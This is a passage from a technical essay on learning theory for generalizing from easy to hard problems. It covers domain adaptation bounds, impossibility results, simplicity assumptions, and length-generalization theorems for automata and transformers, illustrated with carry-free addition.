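$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)]\le{}&\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h,S)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}\\&+\tfrac12\left|d_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q)-d_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q)\right|+\left|e_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q)-e_{D_{\text{easy}}}(Q)\right|.\end{aligned}$$

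The third term involves only rules that the learner gives weight to, so it is often smaller than a worst case over the whole class. It can be estimated from unlabelled problems alone. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) build on this bound in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* and describe the last term as "not estimable without target labels".

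In the earlier example, 4,096 rules fit all 10,000 easy problems, but 3,000 of them fail on every hard problem and 1,096 never fail. If the questions are yes-or-no, two rules drawn at random disagree on a hard problem with probability 39% and are both wrong with probability 54%. The average error is half the disagreement rate plus the rate at which both are wrong, which comes to 73%. If instead 1,096 rules failed and 3,000 succeeded, the rules would still disagree 39% of the time, but both would be wrong only 7% of the time, and the average error would be 27%. Unlabelled hard problems would show how the rules divide but not which side is right. If all 4,096 rules failed on every hard problem, they would never disagree, and their average error would be 100%.

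*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* describes another bound for weighted rules. The bound uses the Rényi divergence where the training data are informative and assumes that the error is small in the rest of the target distribution. With carry-free training data, the rest includes every hard problem, so the assumption amounts to what the supervisor wanted to prove.

### Why the assumptions cannot simply be dropped

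A better algorithm would not remove the need for such assumptions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners given labelled examples from one distribution and unlabelled examples from another. They examined three assumptions: that the two distributions of inputs are similar, that some rule in the class does well on both, and that the right answer to any given input is the same in both (*covariate shift*). They proved that if either of the first two is missing, no such learner is guaranteed to succeed on the second distribution, even if the other two hold.

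Carry-free addition satisfies covariate shift, because the sum of two numbers doesn't depend on where the problem came from. Rule A also does well on both distributions. The only missing condition is similarity between the distributions, and its absence is enough to prevent a guarantee. The right answers could be those of rule A in one possible world and those of rule B in another. The easy labels and the unlabelled problems are the same in both worlds, so a learner returns the same rule in both. Because A and B disagree on every hard problem, each answer that rule gives to a hard problem is wrong in at least one world. Its error rates on hard problems in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 100%, so in one of them it errs at least half the time.

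Importance weighting can also make results worse. Ben David, Lu and their co-authors describe pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly harms it on the other. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) averages a learner's error over a distribution of possible tasks instead of considering the worst case. Someone then has to choose that distribution, much as a user of Wolpert's framework has to say which functions are likely.

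Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target distribution, and the number of labelled examples required depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. If the assumptions hold, this would suit a supervisor who has many hard questions but few answers.

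Another way to relate two distributions that share no inputs is to assume that nearby inputs have similar answers. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that some older bounds compare the two domains' labelling rules on inputs where one is undefined. They instead match inputs from the two distributions so that matched inputs are mostly close together, and compare the labels within each match. Their bound assumes that the rule's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between inputs. Estimating the term that compares labels requires labelled data from both domains.

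In *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes*, Wang, Chang and Wu (2025) trained a model to average four numbers and square the result. The fractional part of every number was below one half in training and at least one half in testing. The error grew as they moved the test range further from the training range, in line with their theory.

Which rule is smoother depends on how we measure distance. If we use the size of the numbers, correct addition is smoother, because raising an input by one always raises the correct answer by one, whereas Rule B's answer drops from 999 to 0 when 499 + 500 becomes 500 + 500. If we count the digits that differ, B is smoother, because changing one input digit changes exactly one digit of B's answer but can change every digit of the correct one, as when 999 + 0 becomes 999 + 1. Choosing the distance brings in the same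 knowledge of arithmetic as choosing a programming language did.

### Difficulty levels as separate domains

Training problems often come in several levels of difficulty, such as the five grades of competition problems that Sun and colleagues used. A rule that works at several levels might seem likely to work at the next. Learning theorists study this kind of extrapolation as *domain generalization*, in which a learner has labelled data from several domains and must do well on a new one.

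One approach is to assume that the domains are themselves drawn at random from some distribution. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025), Dwork, Hu and Shao worked out how many domains are then needed. The answer depends on a *domain shattering dimension*, a rough analogue of the VC dimension for whole domains instead of single inputs.

This is the i.i.d. assumption applied to levels instead of problems. Even if it holds, a useful bound requires many levels. If we treat each level as one example that a rule passes or fails, the Occam bound for a 160-bit rule that passes $k$ random levels limits its chance of failing a new one to $115.5/k$, which guarantees nothing when $k$ is 115 or less. The levels available for training also aren't random draws, because people chose them for being easy enough to label.

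*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) drops the assumption and lets an adversary choose both the training domains and the new one. Its motivating example is a diagnostic tool that learns from patients at large research hospitals and has to work for rural patients elsewhere. The paper assumes only that some rule in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ on every training domain. A rule survives the data if its error is at most $\beta$ on every training domain, where $\beta$ is somewhat larger than $\alpha$. The data give no reason to prefer one surviving rule over another on a new domain, so the paper requires the learner only to do about as well there as the worst of them.

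This guarantee is useful if every survivor does well on the new domain, but it must be weak or vacuous if any survivor does badly. Extra training domains help only if the bad rules fail on at least one of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of many hospitals with identical populations, from which a learner learns no more about a very different population than it would from one hospital. Similarly, if we trained on carry-free sums of one to a hundred digits, Rule B would survive all hundred levels, and the error bound for sums with carries would be 100%. Adding a single level with many carries would eliminate Rule B.

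Even this modest goal takes a lot of data. For $k$ training domains and rules of VC dimension $d$, the number of examples needed in the worst case is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\bigl(d+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr).$$

The requirement holds even if the new domain is fixed before the data are drawn and the rule that works on every training domain makes no mistakes there. It falls sharply if the learner may compete with a larger set of survivors that may each fail on a fraction $\gamma$ of the training domains. The factor $k$ then becomes $1/\gamma$, so with 1,000 domains and $\gamma=0.1$ it drops from 1,000 to 10. But the guarantee gets weaker, because the worst member of a larger set may be worse. This could be a poor choice when the domains are difficulty levels, since the few levels a rule is allowed to fail may be the hardest.

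Dwork and colleagues also asked whether a few labelled examples from the new domain would reduce the amount of data needed from the old ones. For the least favourable class of rules, they do not until there are nearly enough of them to learn from the new domain alone. But choosing between just A and B takes one labelled example from the new domain.

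## When the correct rule is the simplest that fits

Without labelled hard problems, and with no overlap between the easy and hard distributions, a guarantee has to come from an assumption about the correct rule itself. Let $R(h)$ measure the complexity of a rule, for example by its description length. The assumption is that, of all the rules that make no mistakes on the easy distribution, the correct rule $f$ is the least complex:

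$$f=\arg\min_{h:\,L_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)=0}R(h).$$

The assumption is that no rule shorter than the correct one fits the training data. Rule A, which carries, is only 160 bits long, but it fails the assumption because rule B, which doesn't carry, fits the same easy problems in 120 bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a rule like B a *shortcut*, meaning a rule that agrees with the correct rule on all the training inputs and has a shorter description.

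If that is true, the Occam proof needs only a small change to cover hard problems. Suppose a learner returns the shortest rule that fits its sample. Only rules no longer than $f$ can displace it, and by the Kraft inequality there are at most $2^{|f|}$ of them. Each must make some mistakes on easy problems, or it would violate the assumption. If each errs on at least a fraction $\epsilon_0$ of easy problems, the chance that any of them fits $n$ examples is at most $2^{|f|}e^{-\epsilon_0 n}$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner returns $f$ itself, provided that

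$$n\ge\frac{|f|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon_0}.$$

For a correct rule of 160 bits, with $\epsilon_0=1\%$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 11,550 easy examples are enough. The error on hard problems is then zero, however different they are from the easy ones.

### A theorem for models with adjustable parameters

When the answers are noisy, even the correct rule gets some training examples wrong, so a learner can't find it by taking the shortest rule that fits them all. Ge and colleagues prove a version of the result for models described by a list of $d$ numbers, $\beta$. Each $\beta$ gives a probability $p_\beta(y\mid x)$ to every possible answer. The loss on an example is $-\ln p_\beta(y\mid x)$, and $\ell_n(\beta)$ is the average loss on the $n$ easy examples. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the $\beta$ with the lowest average loss. Ge and colleagues use a *regularised* version, which adds a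 penalty for complexity:

$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\bigl[\ell_n(\beta)+\lambda R(\beta)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is a smooth, convex function such as the sum of the squared parameters, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to fit. The theorem assumes that some $\beta^*$ gives the correct probabilities on both easy and hard problems. It also assumes that $\beta^*$ has the lowest $R$ of all parameter settings with the same expected loss on easy problems.

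In the *constant-gap* case, every other setting that fits the easy distribution perfectly has a complexity at least $\Delta$ above that of $\beta^*$. With high probability, the average loss on the sample differs from the expected easy loss by at most $\eta=B_0\sqrt{\log n/n}$, where $B_0$ is a constant. Ge and colleagues set $\lambda=8\eta/\Delta$. Once $n$ is large enough, the learner ends up close to one of the perfect fits, because any other setting has a noticeably higher loss. The penalty near a wrong fit is at least $\lambda\Delta/2=4\eta$ higher than at $\beta^*$, while sampling noise can make the loss there at most $2\eta$ lower than at $\beta^*$. The learner therefore ends up close to $\beta^*$.

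What remains is the ordinary error of estimating $\beta^*$ from a finite sample, plus a small displacement caused by the penalty. The *excess loss*, meaning the learner's expected loss on hard problems minus that of $\beta^*$, is at most

$$c\,\frac{\log n}{n}\left(T+\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. $T$ is large if hard problems depend heavily on parameters that easy problems estimate poorly, and $K$ reflects how strongly the penalty pulls the estimate away from $\beta^*$. Apart from the logarithm, the bound falls as $1/n$.

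The penalty has to outweigh sampling noise, so a smaller gap requires a larger $\lambda$, which also pulls the estimate further from the correct parameters. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the second term, so the learner needs roughly four times as much data to offset the increase. The bound also applies only above a minimum sample size, which grows as the gap shrinks. In noise-free addition, a gap of one bit would be enough, since the learner can compare the lengths of rules that fit exactly.

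The *vanishing-gap* case is meant for models in which the perfect fits form a continuous surface, so that some are almost as simple as $\beta^*$. Ge and colleagues require such near-rivals to be almost identical to it. If a perfect fit $\beta_0$ exceeds $\beta^*$ in complexity by a small amount $\Delta$, then

$$\|\beta_0-\beta^*\|\le\Delta^{\tau},\qquad \tau\ge 9.$$

The excess loss then falls roughly as $n^{-1+2/(3\tau)}$, which is $n^{-0.93}$ for $\tau=9$ and approaches $1/n$ as $\tau$ grows.

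As stated, this condition requires a rival with an excess complexity of 0.1 to lie within a billionth of $\beta^*$. Because $R$ is smooth, moving a small distance $r$ from $\beta^*$ changes the complexity by at most $Cr$ for some constant $C$. The condition would then require $r\le(Cr)^9$, which is false for small positive $r$. It therefore cannot hold when perfect fits come arbitrarily close to $\beta^*$, which is the case it was meant to cover. The constant-gap theorem avoids this by requiring the easy data to determine every parameter in the neighbourhood of each perfect fit.

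Even there, the argument needs to be amended for ordinary networks. Reordering a network's hidden units changes neither its answers nor its sum of squared weights, so the gap between the two versions is zero. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest treating equivalent weight settings as one, but leave the proof to future work.

### The experiments behind the assumption

Ge and colleagues arrived at the assumption through their image generator, which drew circles in four unseen combinations of size, colour and background. The generator was a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. It was trained on a baseline combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The unseen combinations differed from the baseline in two or three attributes. The training data therefore included both values of every attribute, and only the combinations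 were new.

The small network was trained to copy, which is a simpler version of the task. Its mean squared error was 0.0006 in training and between 0.004 and 0.016 on the four unseen corners of the cube, so it copied well there but less precisely. The networks that Ge and colleagues trained to deviate from copying on those corners had larger weights.

These results make the assumption plausible for copying but don't establish it. The assumption concerns every rule that fits the four training corners, but the comparison covers only rivals that the researchers built by distorting the correct rule, so it could not have revealed a rule simpler than copying. The comparison also uses the weights that training happened to reach, and smaller weights might produce the same answers. Finally, the copying network was trained on squared error alone, so any preference for small weights came from the training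 procedure, not from the explicit penalty in the theorem.

### When a simpler rule also fits

The part of the proof that shows the learner ends up near $\beta^*$ uses only the easy distribution. The same argument applies to the simplest rule that fits perfectly, whether or not that rule is correct. If it is wrong, more data brings the learner closer to the wrong rule.

Addition shows this even when the learner is given the carries. Let $u$ be rule B's answer to a problem and $v$ the total value of the carries that B drops, so that the correct sum is $u+v$. For 357 + 416, $u$ is 763 and $v$ is 10. Suppose the learner receives both numbers and predicts $\beta_1u+\beta_2v$, with a penalty on $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2$. On easy problems $v$ is always zero, so $\beta_2$ has no effect on the fit and the penalty sets it to exactly zero. As the penalty shrinks with more data, $\beta_1$ approaches 1, so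 the learner converges on $(1,0)$, which is rule B. The penalty favors these weights over the correct ones, $(1,1)$, which have twice the sum of squares. This example lies outside the constant-gap theorem because easy data don't constrain $\beta_2$, but the penalty likewise selects the simplest fit.

Yang and colleagues give two more examples. In one, a learner must recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones, after training on every string of up to four symbols. A list of the two positive cases, 01 and 0011, can be shorter than a procedure that counts, but it rejects every longer string of the right form. In the other, the learner must decide whether two marked points lie opposite each other on a ring. If the points in every negative training example lie on separate rings, the learner can fit the training data by checking only whether the points are connected.

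More data does help if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a learner that minimises total description length will switch from a simple, unreliable rule to a more complex, robust one. The switch happens when the bits saved on the data pay for the longer rule:

$$n>\frac{\text{extra bits for the robust rule}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}.$$

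If a rule needs 40 extra bits but saves 0.01 bits per example, the learner switches to it after 4,000 examples. Rule A saves nothing over B, because B never errs on easy problems, so the learner never switches to A.

Marty and colleagues also describe a case in which too much data does harm. Some details of an input may reveal its source, and a complex rule can use them to predict better than the robust rule. With enough data, the learner adopts the complex rule, which can fail on inputs from a new source. Here the robust rule is simpler but fits the training distribution less well, so the assumption of Ge and colleagues fails for a different reason. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks added, and the features that neural networks relied on changed with the amount of data as predicted.

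### Simplicity depends on how we describe the rules

In the addition example, the penalty led to the wrong rule partly because of how we wrote the prediction. We could have written it as $\gamma_1(u+v)+\gamma_2v$ instead, which covers the same set of rules, with $\beta_1=\gamma_1$ and $\beta_2=\gamma_1+\gamma_2$. On easy problems, the same form of penalty applied to the same data now sets $\gamma_2$ to zero, and the learner converges on $u+v$, the correct sum.

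Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that an individual rule is simple only relative to a language or a choice of parameters. They examine why large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A popular explanation is that training is biased toward the simplest of the many rules that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect accuracy with the simplicity of a whole class of rules, and that they know of no comparable theorem for individual rules. Calling small weights "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor. They add that non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed networks still depend on the assumption, because those bounds are tight only if the rules that fit are also compressible under the chosen prior. The theorem of Ge and colleagues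 takes the same assumption as a premise.

Different measures of complexity can favour different networks. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.1 and 0.02234. A penalty on size is lower for 0.02234, but 0.1 has the shorter description because it can be written as 1/10, while 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000. In the paper's experiments, an evolutionary search modified small recurrent networks that started as perfect solutions to language tasks. One task was to predict strings of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s. With a penalty on squared weights, the search replaced the perfect 139-bit network with a 600-bit one whose test loss was 11.4% above the optimum. With a penalty on description length, it kept a 139-bit network, and the test loss stayed within 0.1% of the optimum.

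Penalizing description length isn't always the safer choice, however. On a small fragment of English, the same penalty shrank the network from 870 bits to 414 with no loss of fit on the training sample, but the shorter network assigned zero probability to at least one correct continuation in the test set. Like rule B, it had dropped something the training data didn't require.

A designer can also change which rules count as simple by limiting what a model reads. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of a six-layer network to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with answers from 0 to 9. One version read the entire record of its working. The other, recursive version solved each subproblem in a fresh context containing only that subproblem, and passed back only the answer. Both were at least 99.6% accurate on records up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times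 that long, the first version fell to 24.5%, while the recursive one scored 99.3%. Beyond five times the limit, the first version scored 9.7%, about the same as guessing, and the recursive one scored 76.4%.

In theory, the two versions have similar Occam bounds on the training distribution, because a network that reads everything can imitate the recursive one with only a slightly longer description. But it can also use shorter rules that rely on irrelevant parts of the record. Yang and colleagues prove that if such a rule is shorter than every fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem, it must get some training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone. Otherwise, the same rule applied to each subproblem alone would be a fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem, and it would be no longer than the original. The restriction helps because the designer already knows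 that the answer to a subproblem doesn't depend on its surroundings. Aaronson and colleagues build in knowledge in a similar way by limiting a rule to a few features.

### How much of parameter space gives the right answers

One can also ask how common the correct rule is among all parameter settings of a given network design. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, draw every parameter uniformly from a fixed range and calculate the chance that the network is right on every input of length $n$. This chance is the weight that a uniform PAC-Bayes prior gives to networks that are perfect at that length. They study one-layer transformers, small versions of the design behind language models, on four tasks with strings of zeros and ones. The accuracies below are averages over 20 networks trained on strings of up to 51 symbols and tested on strings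 of 511.

| Task | Correct answer | Share of settings that are exactly right | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | the first symbol | constant | 100% |
| MAJORITY | whether most symbols are 1 | proportional to $1/(n\log n)$ | 82.6% |
| INDEX | the symbol at a requested position | proportional to $1/n^3$ | 59.6% |
| PARITY | whether the number of 1s is odd | zero for long strings | not tested |

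The faster the share shrinks, the worse the networks did on long strings. For MAJORITY, the network must place a cutoff between two counts that differ by one, which takes more precision as the strings get longer. For PARITY, the right answer flips with every additional 1, and a network with $h$ hidden units can't produce enough flips once $n$ exceeds $h+1$. Beyond that length, no setting of the parameters is correct, so preferring some settings over others can't help.

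These shares also limit what training on short strings can guarantee. If we draw a setting at random from those that are perfect at length 51, the chance that it is also perfect at length 511 is at most the share for length 511 divided by the share for length 51. Ignoring constant factors, this ratio is about 6% for MAJORITY and 0.1% for INDEX. The measured accuracies are much higher because an imperfect network can still be right on most strings.

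The one exception to the pattern came when Zhu and Chiang gave the MAJORITY network position information as sine and cosine waves. The share shrank much faster, as $1/(n^3\log n)$, but accuracy at ten times the training length was 87.5%, no worse than before. A rare solution may still be easy to reach, because actual training doesn't draw parameters uniformly but starts from particular values and moves them in particular directions. The results also cover only single-layer networks.

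The analysis was nonetheless useful for improving the INDEX network. To pick out position $k$, two combinations of the network's parameters must be almost exactly zero, because the network multiplies any error in them by $k^2$ and $k$ respectively. The permitted errors shrink as $1/n^2$ and $1/n$, so the share falls as their product, $1/n^3$. Zhu and Chiang changed the design so that the larger error no longer grew with length. The share then fell only as $1/n$, and accuracy at length 511 rose to 85.1%. Because they knew the task, they could redesign the network around it to make the correct rule more common.

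### What could support the assumption

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three reasons for expecting simple rules to be right. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Even a simple world would not guarantee that the simplest rule fitting the easy problems also works on hard ones. School addition is simple, but rule B fits the easy cases with fewer bits.

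Another reason the correct rule may be the simplest that fits is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. In the easy-to-hard setting, this can instead favour an incorrect rule. If a labeller keeps only the problems that don't require a difficult step, the data become simpler than the task, and a rule without that step will fit them.

Knowledge of a particular field gives the most promising reason to assume that the correct rule is the simplest that fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who attribute the success of neural networks on photographs to specific statistical regularities in real images. Someone who knows that a circle's size has nothing to do with its colour has good reason to expect the image generator's rule to carry over to new combinations. Someone who knows about carries can see that the assumption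 fails for carry-free addition. A supervisor who doesn't understand the hard problems may not know which of these cases applies.

Without labeling any hard problems, the supervisor can search for shortcuts, meaning shorter rules that fit the easy data but answer hard problems differently. Finding one shows that the longer rule isn't the simplest fit. A failed search is weaker evidence that no shortcut exists, because no computer could search all rules of up to 160 bits. Whether one exists depends on the distribution of easy problems as well as on the correct rule, so a supervisor who can choose which easy problems to label may be able to eliminate shortcuts without changing the measure of complexity.

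## When the easy cases single out the rule

A supervisor who chooses the easy problems can aim for a set on which two simple rules never match unless they also match everywhere else. Let $E$ be the set of easy problems and $c$ a limit on complexity. The *agreement condition* holds if, for any two rules $h$ and $h'$ of complexity at most $c$,

$$h(x)=h'(x)\ \text{for every easy } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(x)=h'(x)\ \text{for every hard } x.$$

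Suppose this condition holds, the correct rule has complexity at most $c$, and the learner returns the simplest rule that fits all of $E$. The returned rule is no more complex than the correct one, so both fall within the limit. They agree on every easy problem, so by the condition they also agree on every hard one. The hard error is therefore zero, and the argument involves no probabilities.

A supervisor who assumes that the correct rule is the simplest that fits is making a claim about a rule that perhaps nobody has written down. The agreement condition concerns only the class of rules and the easy set, so in principle the supervisor can check it without knowing any answers, but must still assume that the correct rule's complexity is at most $c$. If the condition fails, two rules within that limit agree on $E$ but differ on a hard problem. Either could be correct, and a learner that sees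 only the easy answers must return the same rule whichever one is.

For example, two polynomials of degree at most $d$ that agree at more than $d$ inputs are the same polynomial, even in arithmetic modulo a prime such as 19. In the data from Ebtekar and colleagues' example, the inputs 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. These three points single out $f_1(x)=x$ among polynomials of degree at most two, but not among those of degree at most three, because the rival rule $f_2$ is a cubic that also fits them.

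In the carry-free addition example, the condition fails once $c$ is large enough to admit rule A, which carries. Rule B is shorter, so it is admitted too, and it gives the same answers as A on every easy problem.

### Why the size of the class is not enough

For any three equally weighted rules and any distribution, an Occam bound needs about 570 examples to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that every rule consistent with them errs at most 1% of the time.

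Whether the easy cases single out the rule depends on both the possible rules and the easy inputs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that even with three possible rules, no number of labelled inputs is always enough. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs and the questions are yes-or-no. At least two of the three rules must give the same answer on each input. Since there are only three pairs of rules, some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the easy set consists of a million of those, the two rules fit exactly the same labels, and no learner can tell which is correct. The Occam bound still holds, because either rule would be right on fresh draws from the same million inputs.

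Yang, Li and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of this kind depends on both the class of rules and the order in which inputs become available. They allow any order that reveals the inputs in finite batches and eventually reaches all of them. Researchers have studied ordering by length most.

### From "eventually" to a definite length

Suppose the easy problems are all strings of up to $N$ symbols, and the hard problems are all longer strings. A learner that gets the longer strings right has achieved *length generalization*. In 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that a learner eventually succeeds at this kind of task if it goes through a fixed list of candidate rules and returns the first one that fits the data.

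Suppose the correct rule is number 1,000 on the list. Each of the 999 rules before it either gives the same answers everywhere or errs on some string of finite length. Once the data include at least one such string for every wrong rule before number 1,000, the learner returns a correct rule and never changes its answers again. Gold called this *identification in the limit*. The method works for any class of rules that a computer can list, provided every rule gives an answer for every string.

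The learner gets no signal when it has reached the correct rule. Yang, Li and colleagues give the example of a class that contains "reject every string" and, for each string, a rule that accepts only that string. If "reject every string" is correct and comes first on the list, the learner is right from the start, but infinitely many other rules still fit the data, however much it sees. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't help a supervisor decide when to stop training and start relying on the answers.

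Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask how long the training strings must be as a function of the correct rule's complexity. They define the *length complexity* $N(c)$ as the smallest $n$ for which

$$\text{any two different rules of complexity at most } c \text{ differ on some string of length at most } n.$$

This is the smallest length at which the agreement condition holds. It is finite if only finitely many rules have complexity at most $c$, because any two distinct rules disagree on some finite string.

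Chen and colleagues' learner, the *Minimum-Complexity Interpolator*, returns the simplest rule that fits every training string. When complexity means program length, this is minimum description length with no training errors allowed. They prove that no learner can guarantee success for all rules of complexity at most $c$ with shorter training strings than this one needs. If the strings are shorter than $N(c)$, two of these rules have identical training data, so every learner fails on at least one of them. At length $N(c)$ or more, the simplest fit is correct, by the argument for the agreement condition. The learner doesn't need $c$ as an input, but the supervisor needs it to judge whether the training strings are long enough.

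### Rules with a limited memory

A *finite automaton* is a rule that reads a string one symbol at a time. Its only memory is which of a fixed number of *states* it is in. The current state and the symbol it reads determine the next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Chen and colleagues measure complexity by the number of states, and show that for automata with at most $c$ states, all strings up to length $2c-2$ are enough to single out the rule.

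The proof bounds the number of symbols needed to reach each state of the smallest correct automaton and to tell the states apart. Sorting the states into accepting and rejecting groups takes no further symbols. Tests of one symbol, then two, and so on split a group whenever two of its states give different results. If one round splits nothing, no later round will either, and any states still together could be merged. The smallest automaton has no such states, so every round splits at least one group until all $c$ states are separate. Starting from two groups, that takes at most $c-2$ rounds, so a test needs at most $c-2$ symbols. Reaching a state takes at most $c-1$ symbols, and following one of its transitions takes one more. The strings required therefore have at most $c+(c-2)=2c-2$ symbols.

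The rule "accept binary strings of length at least 5" needs an automaton with six states, to count from zero up to five and then stay there. All 31 strings of up to four symbols are labeled "reject". A one-state automaton that rejects everything fits them perfectly, so the learner returns it, and it is wrong on every longer string.

Strings of length 5 eliminate "reject all", and no other automaton with fewer than six states fits them. But 36 automata with six states do, because the data don't show where the sixth state leads after a zero or a one. One of them accepts only strings of length 5, 11, 17 and so on. Adding the strings of length 6 eliminates all but the correct one. The theorem guarantees success only once the data reach length 10, because it covers every rule with up to six states. A supervisor who doesn't know the correct rule can't assume it is one of the easier ones to identify.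 With strings of up to four symbols, the guarantee holds only if the correct rule has at most three states.

Automata can also check sums. A claimed sum can be written as a string of columns from right to left, each containing the two digits to be added and the digit claimed as the answer. An automaton needs three states to check it: no carry is waiting, a carry is waiting, or a mistake has occurred. It accepts if it finishes with no carry waiting. The argument for $2c-2$ works with any set of symbols, so all strings of up to four columns single out the correct checker among automata with at most three states, for numbers of any length. If the class and the correct rule stay the same but the easy set contains only columns whose two digits add up to less than ten, a two-state automaton that ignores carries fits every training label, however long the strings are.

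This example also shows how much the theorem assumes. There are 1,000 possible columns, so the supervisor would have to label about a trillion strings of up to four columns, most of them incorrect sums. The theorem also assumes a perfect search for the simplest rule. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this search is intractable in general. Even finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples is NP-hard, so no one knows an efficient method. They study the ideal learner because real training methods are so difficult to analyse.

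### When nobody can compute the threshold

For automata, a supervisor can calculate a sufficient length from the number of states. For some other classes, a sufficient length exists for every $c$, but no program can compute it from $c$. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound on $N(c)$ exists exactly when the *equivalence problem* for the class is decidable, that is, when some program can always determine whether two descriptions define the same rule.

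A bound would settle whether two descriptions of complexity at most $c$ give the same rule, because we could compare the rules on every string up to the bound. If they agree on all those strings, they agree on every string, by the definition of $N(c)$. Otherwise, they are different rules.

Conversely, a program that can decide equivalence can calculate $N(c)$. It goes through every pair of descriptions of complexity at most $c$ and discards the equivalent pairs. For each remaining pair, it tries longer and longer strings until the rules differ. It then takes the greatest length reached across all these pairs. Each search ends because the two rules differ on some string. Without a way to recognise equivalent pairs, a search could run forever on two descriptions of the same rule.

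*Context-free grammars* fail this test. They describe nested structures such as balanced brackets or the syntax of programming languages, and no program can decide in general whether two of them describe the same set of strings. So no computable function of the grammars' size gives a string length that is always sufficient to tell two of them apart. Gold's learner still finds the right grammar eventually. Chen and colleagues show that the same problem arises even for *linear* grammars, a simpler kind in which each replacement step introduces at most one new symbol to expand.

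The description lengths in Occam bounds have the same problem. A general-purpose programming language can express any context-free grammar as a program that always halts, with some extra code. A computable threshold for halting programs of a given length would therefore give a computable threshold for grammars, and none exists. Knowing that the correct rule fits in a few lines of code is enough to bound error under the training distribution, but it is generally not enough to calculate how far the easy cases must extend before they determine the hard ones.

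### Transformers and counting programs

Transformers process text with *attention*, which takes weighted averages over earlier positions. Theorists often study them through C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, compare a weighted sum of such counts with a constant, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". A program can recognise balanced brackets nested at most four deep by checking that the opening brackets so far outnumber the closing ones by zero to four at every position, and that the two counts are equal at the end. This takes two *layers* of counting, because the program checks every position by counting the positions where a condition on other counts fails.

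*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a result like Gold's for transformers with an idealised learner, but does not give a definite length. C-RASP is also a useful guide to practice. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), trained transformers generalised to longer strings on the tasks that C-RASP can express and usually failed on the others.

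Chen and colleagues found definite lengths for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. A one-layer program of their kind accepts a string of $n$ zeros and ones if

$$am-bn>d,$$

where $m$ is the number of ones and the whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $d$ are at most $T$ in size. Setting $a=2$, $b=1$ and $d=0$ accepts strings in which ones are the majority. Training strings up to a length proportional to $T^2$ are enough to identify any such program. Their two-layer programs make $K$ checks at each position, each of which compares the share of ones so far with some fraction. The program then compares a weighted sum of the number of successful checks with a multiple of the string's length. For these, a length of $T$ raised to a power proportional to $K$ is enough.

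They left open whether such bounds exist for C-RASP in general. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP programs with two or more layers. The same holds for transformers with two or more layers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute.

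The proof translates equations into programs. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a method of deciding whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. A string can represent a possible solution by the number of times each letter occurs in it. To verify that $x\cdot y=z$, the program checks that the $z$'s appear in separate blocks, one for each $y$, and that each block has as many $z$'s as the string has $x$'s. It can do this by counting, and sums are easier to check. So for every equation, some two-layer program accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution. Given a computable length bound, we could compare this program with "reject all" on every string up to the bound. If they agreed on all of them, the equation would have no solution, so the bound would give us a method for solving Hilbert's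 problem.

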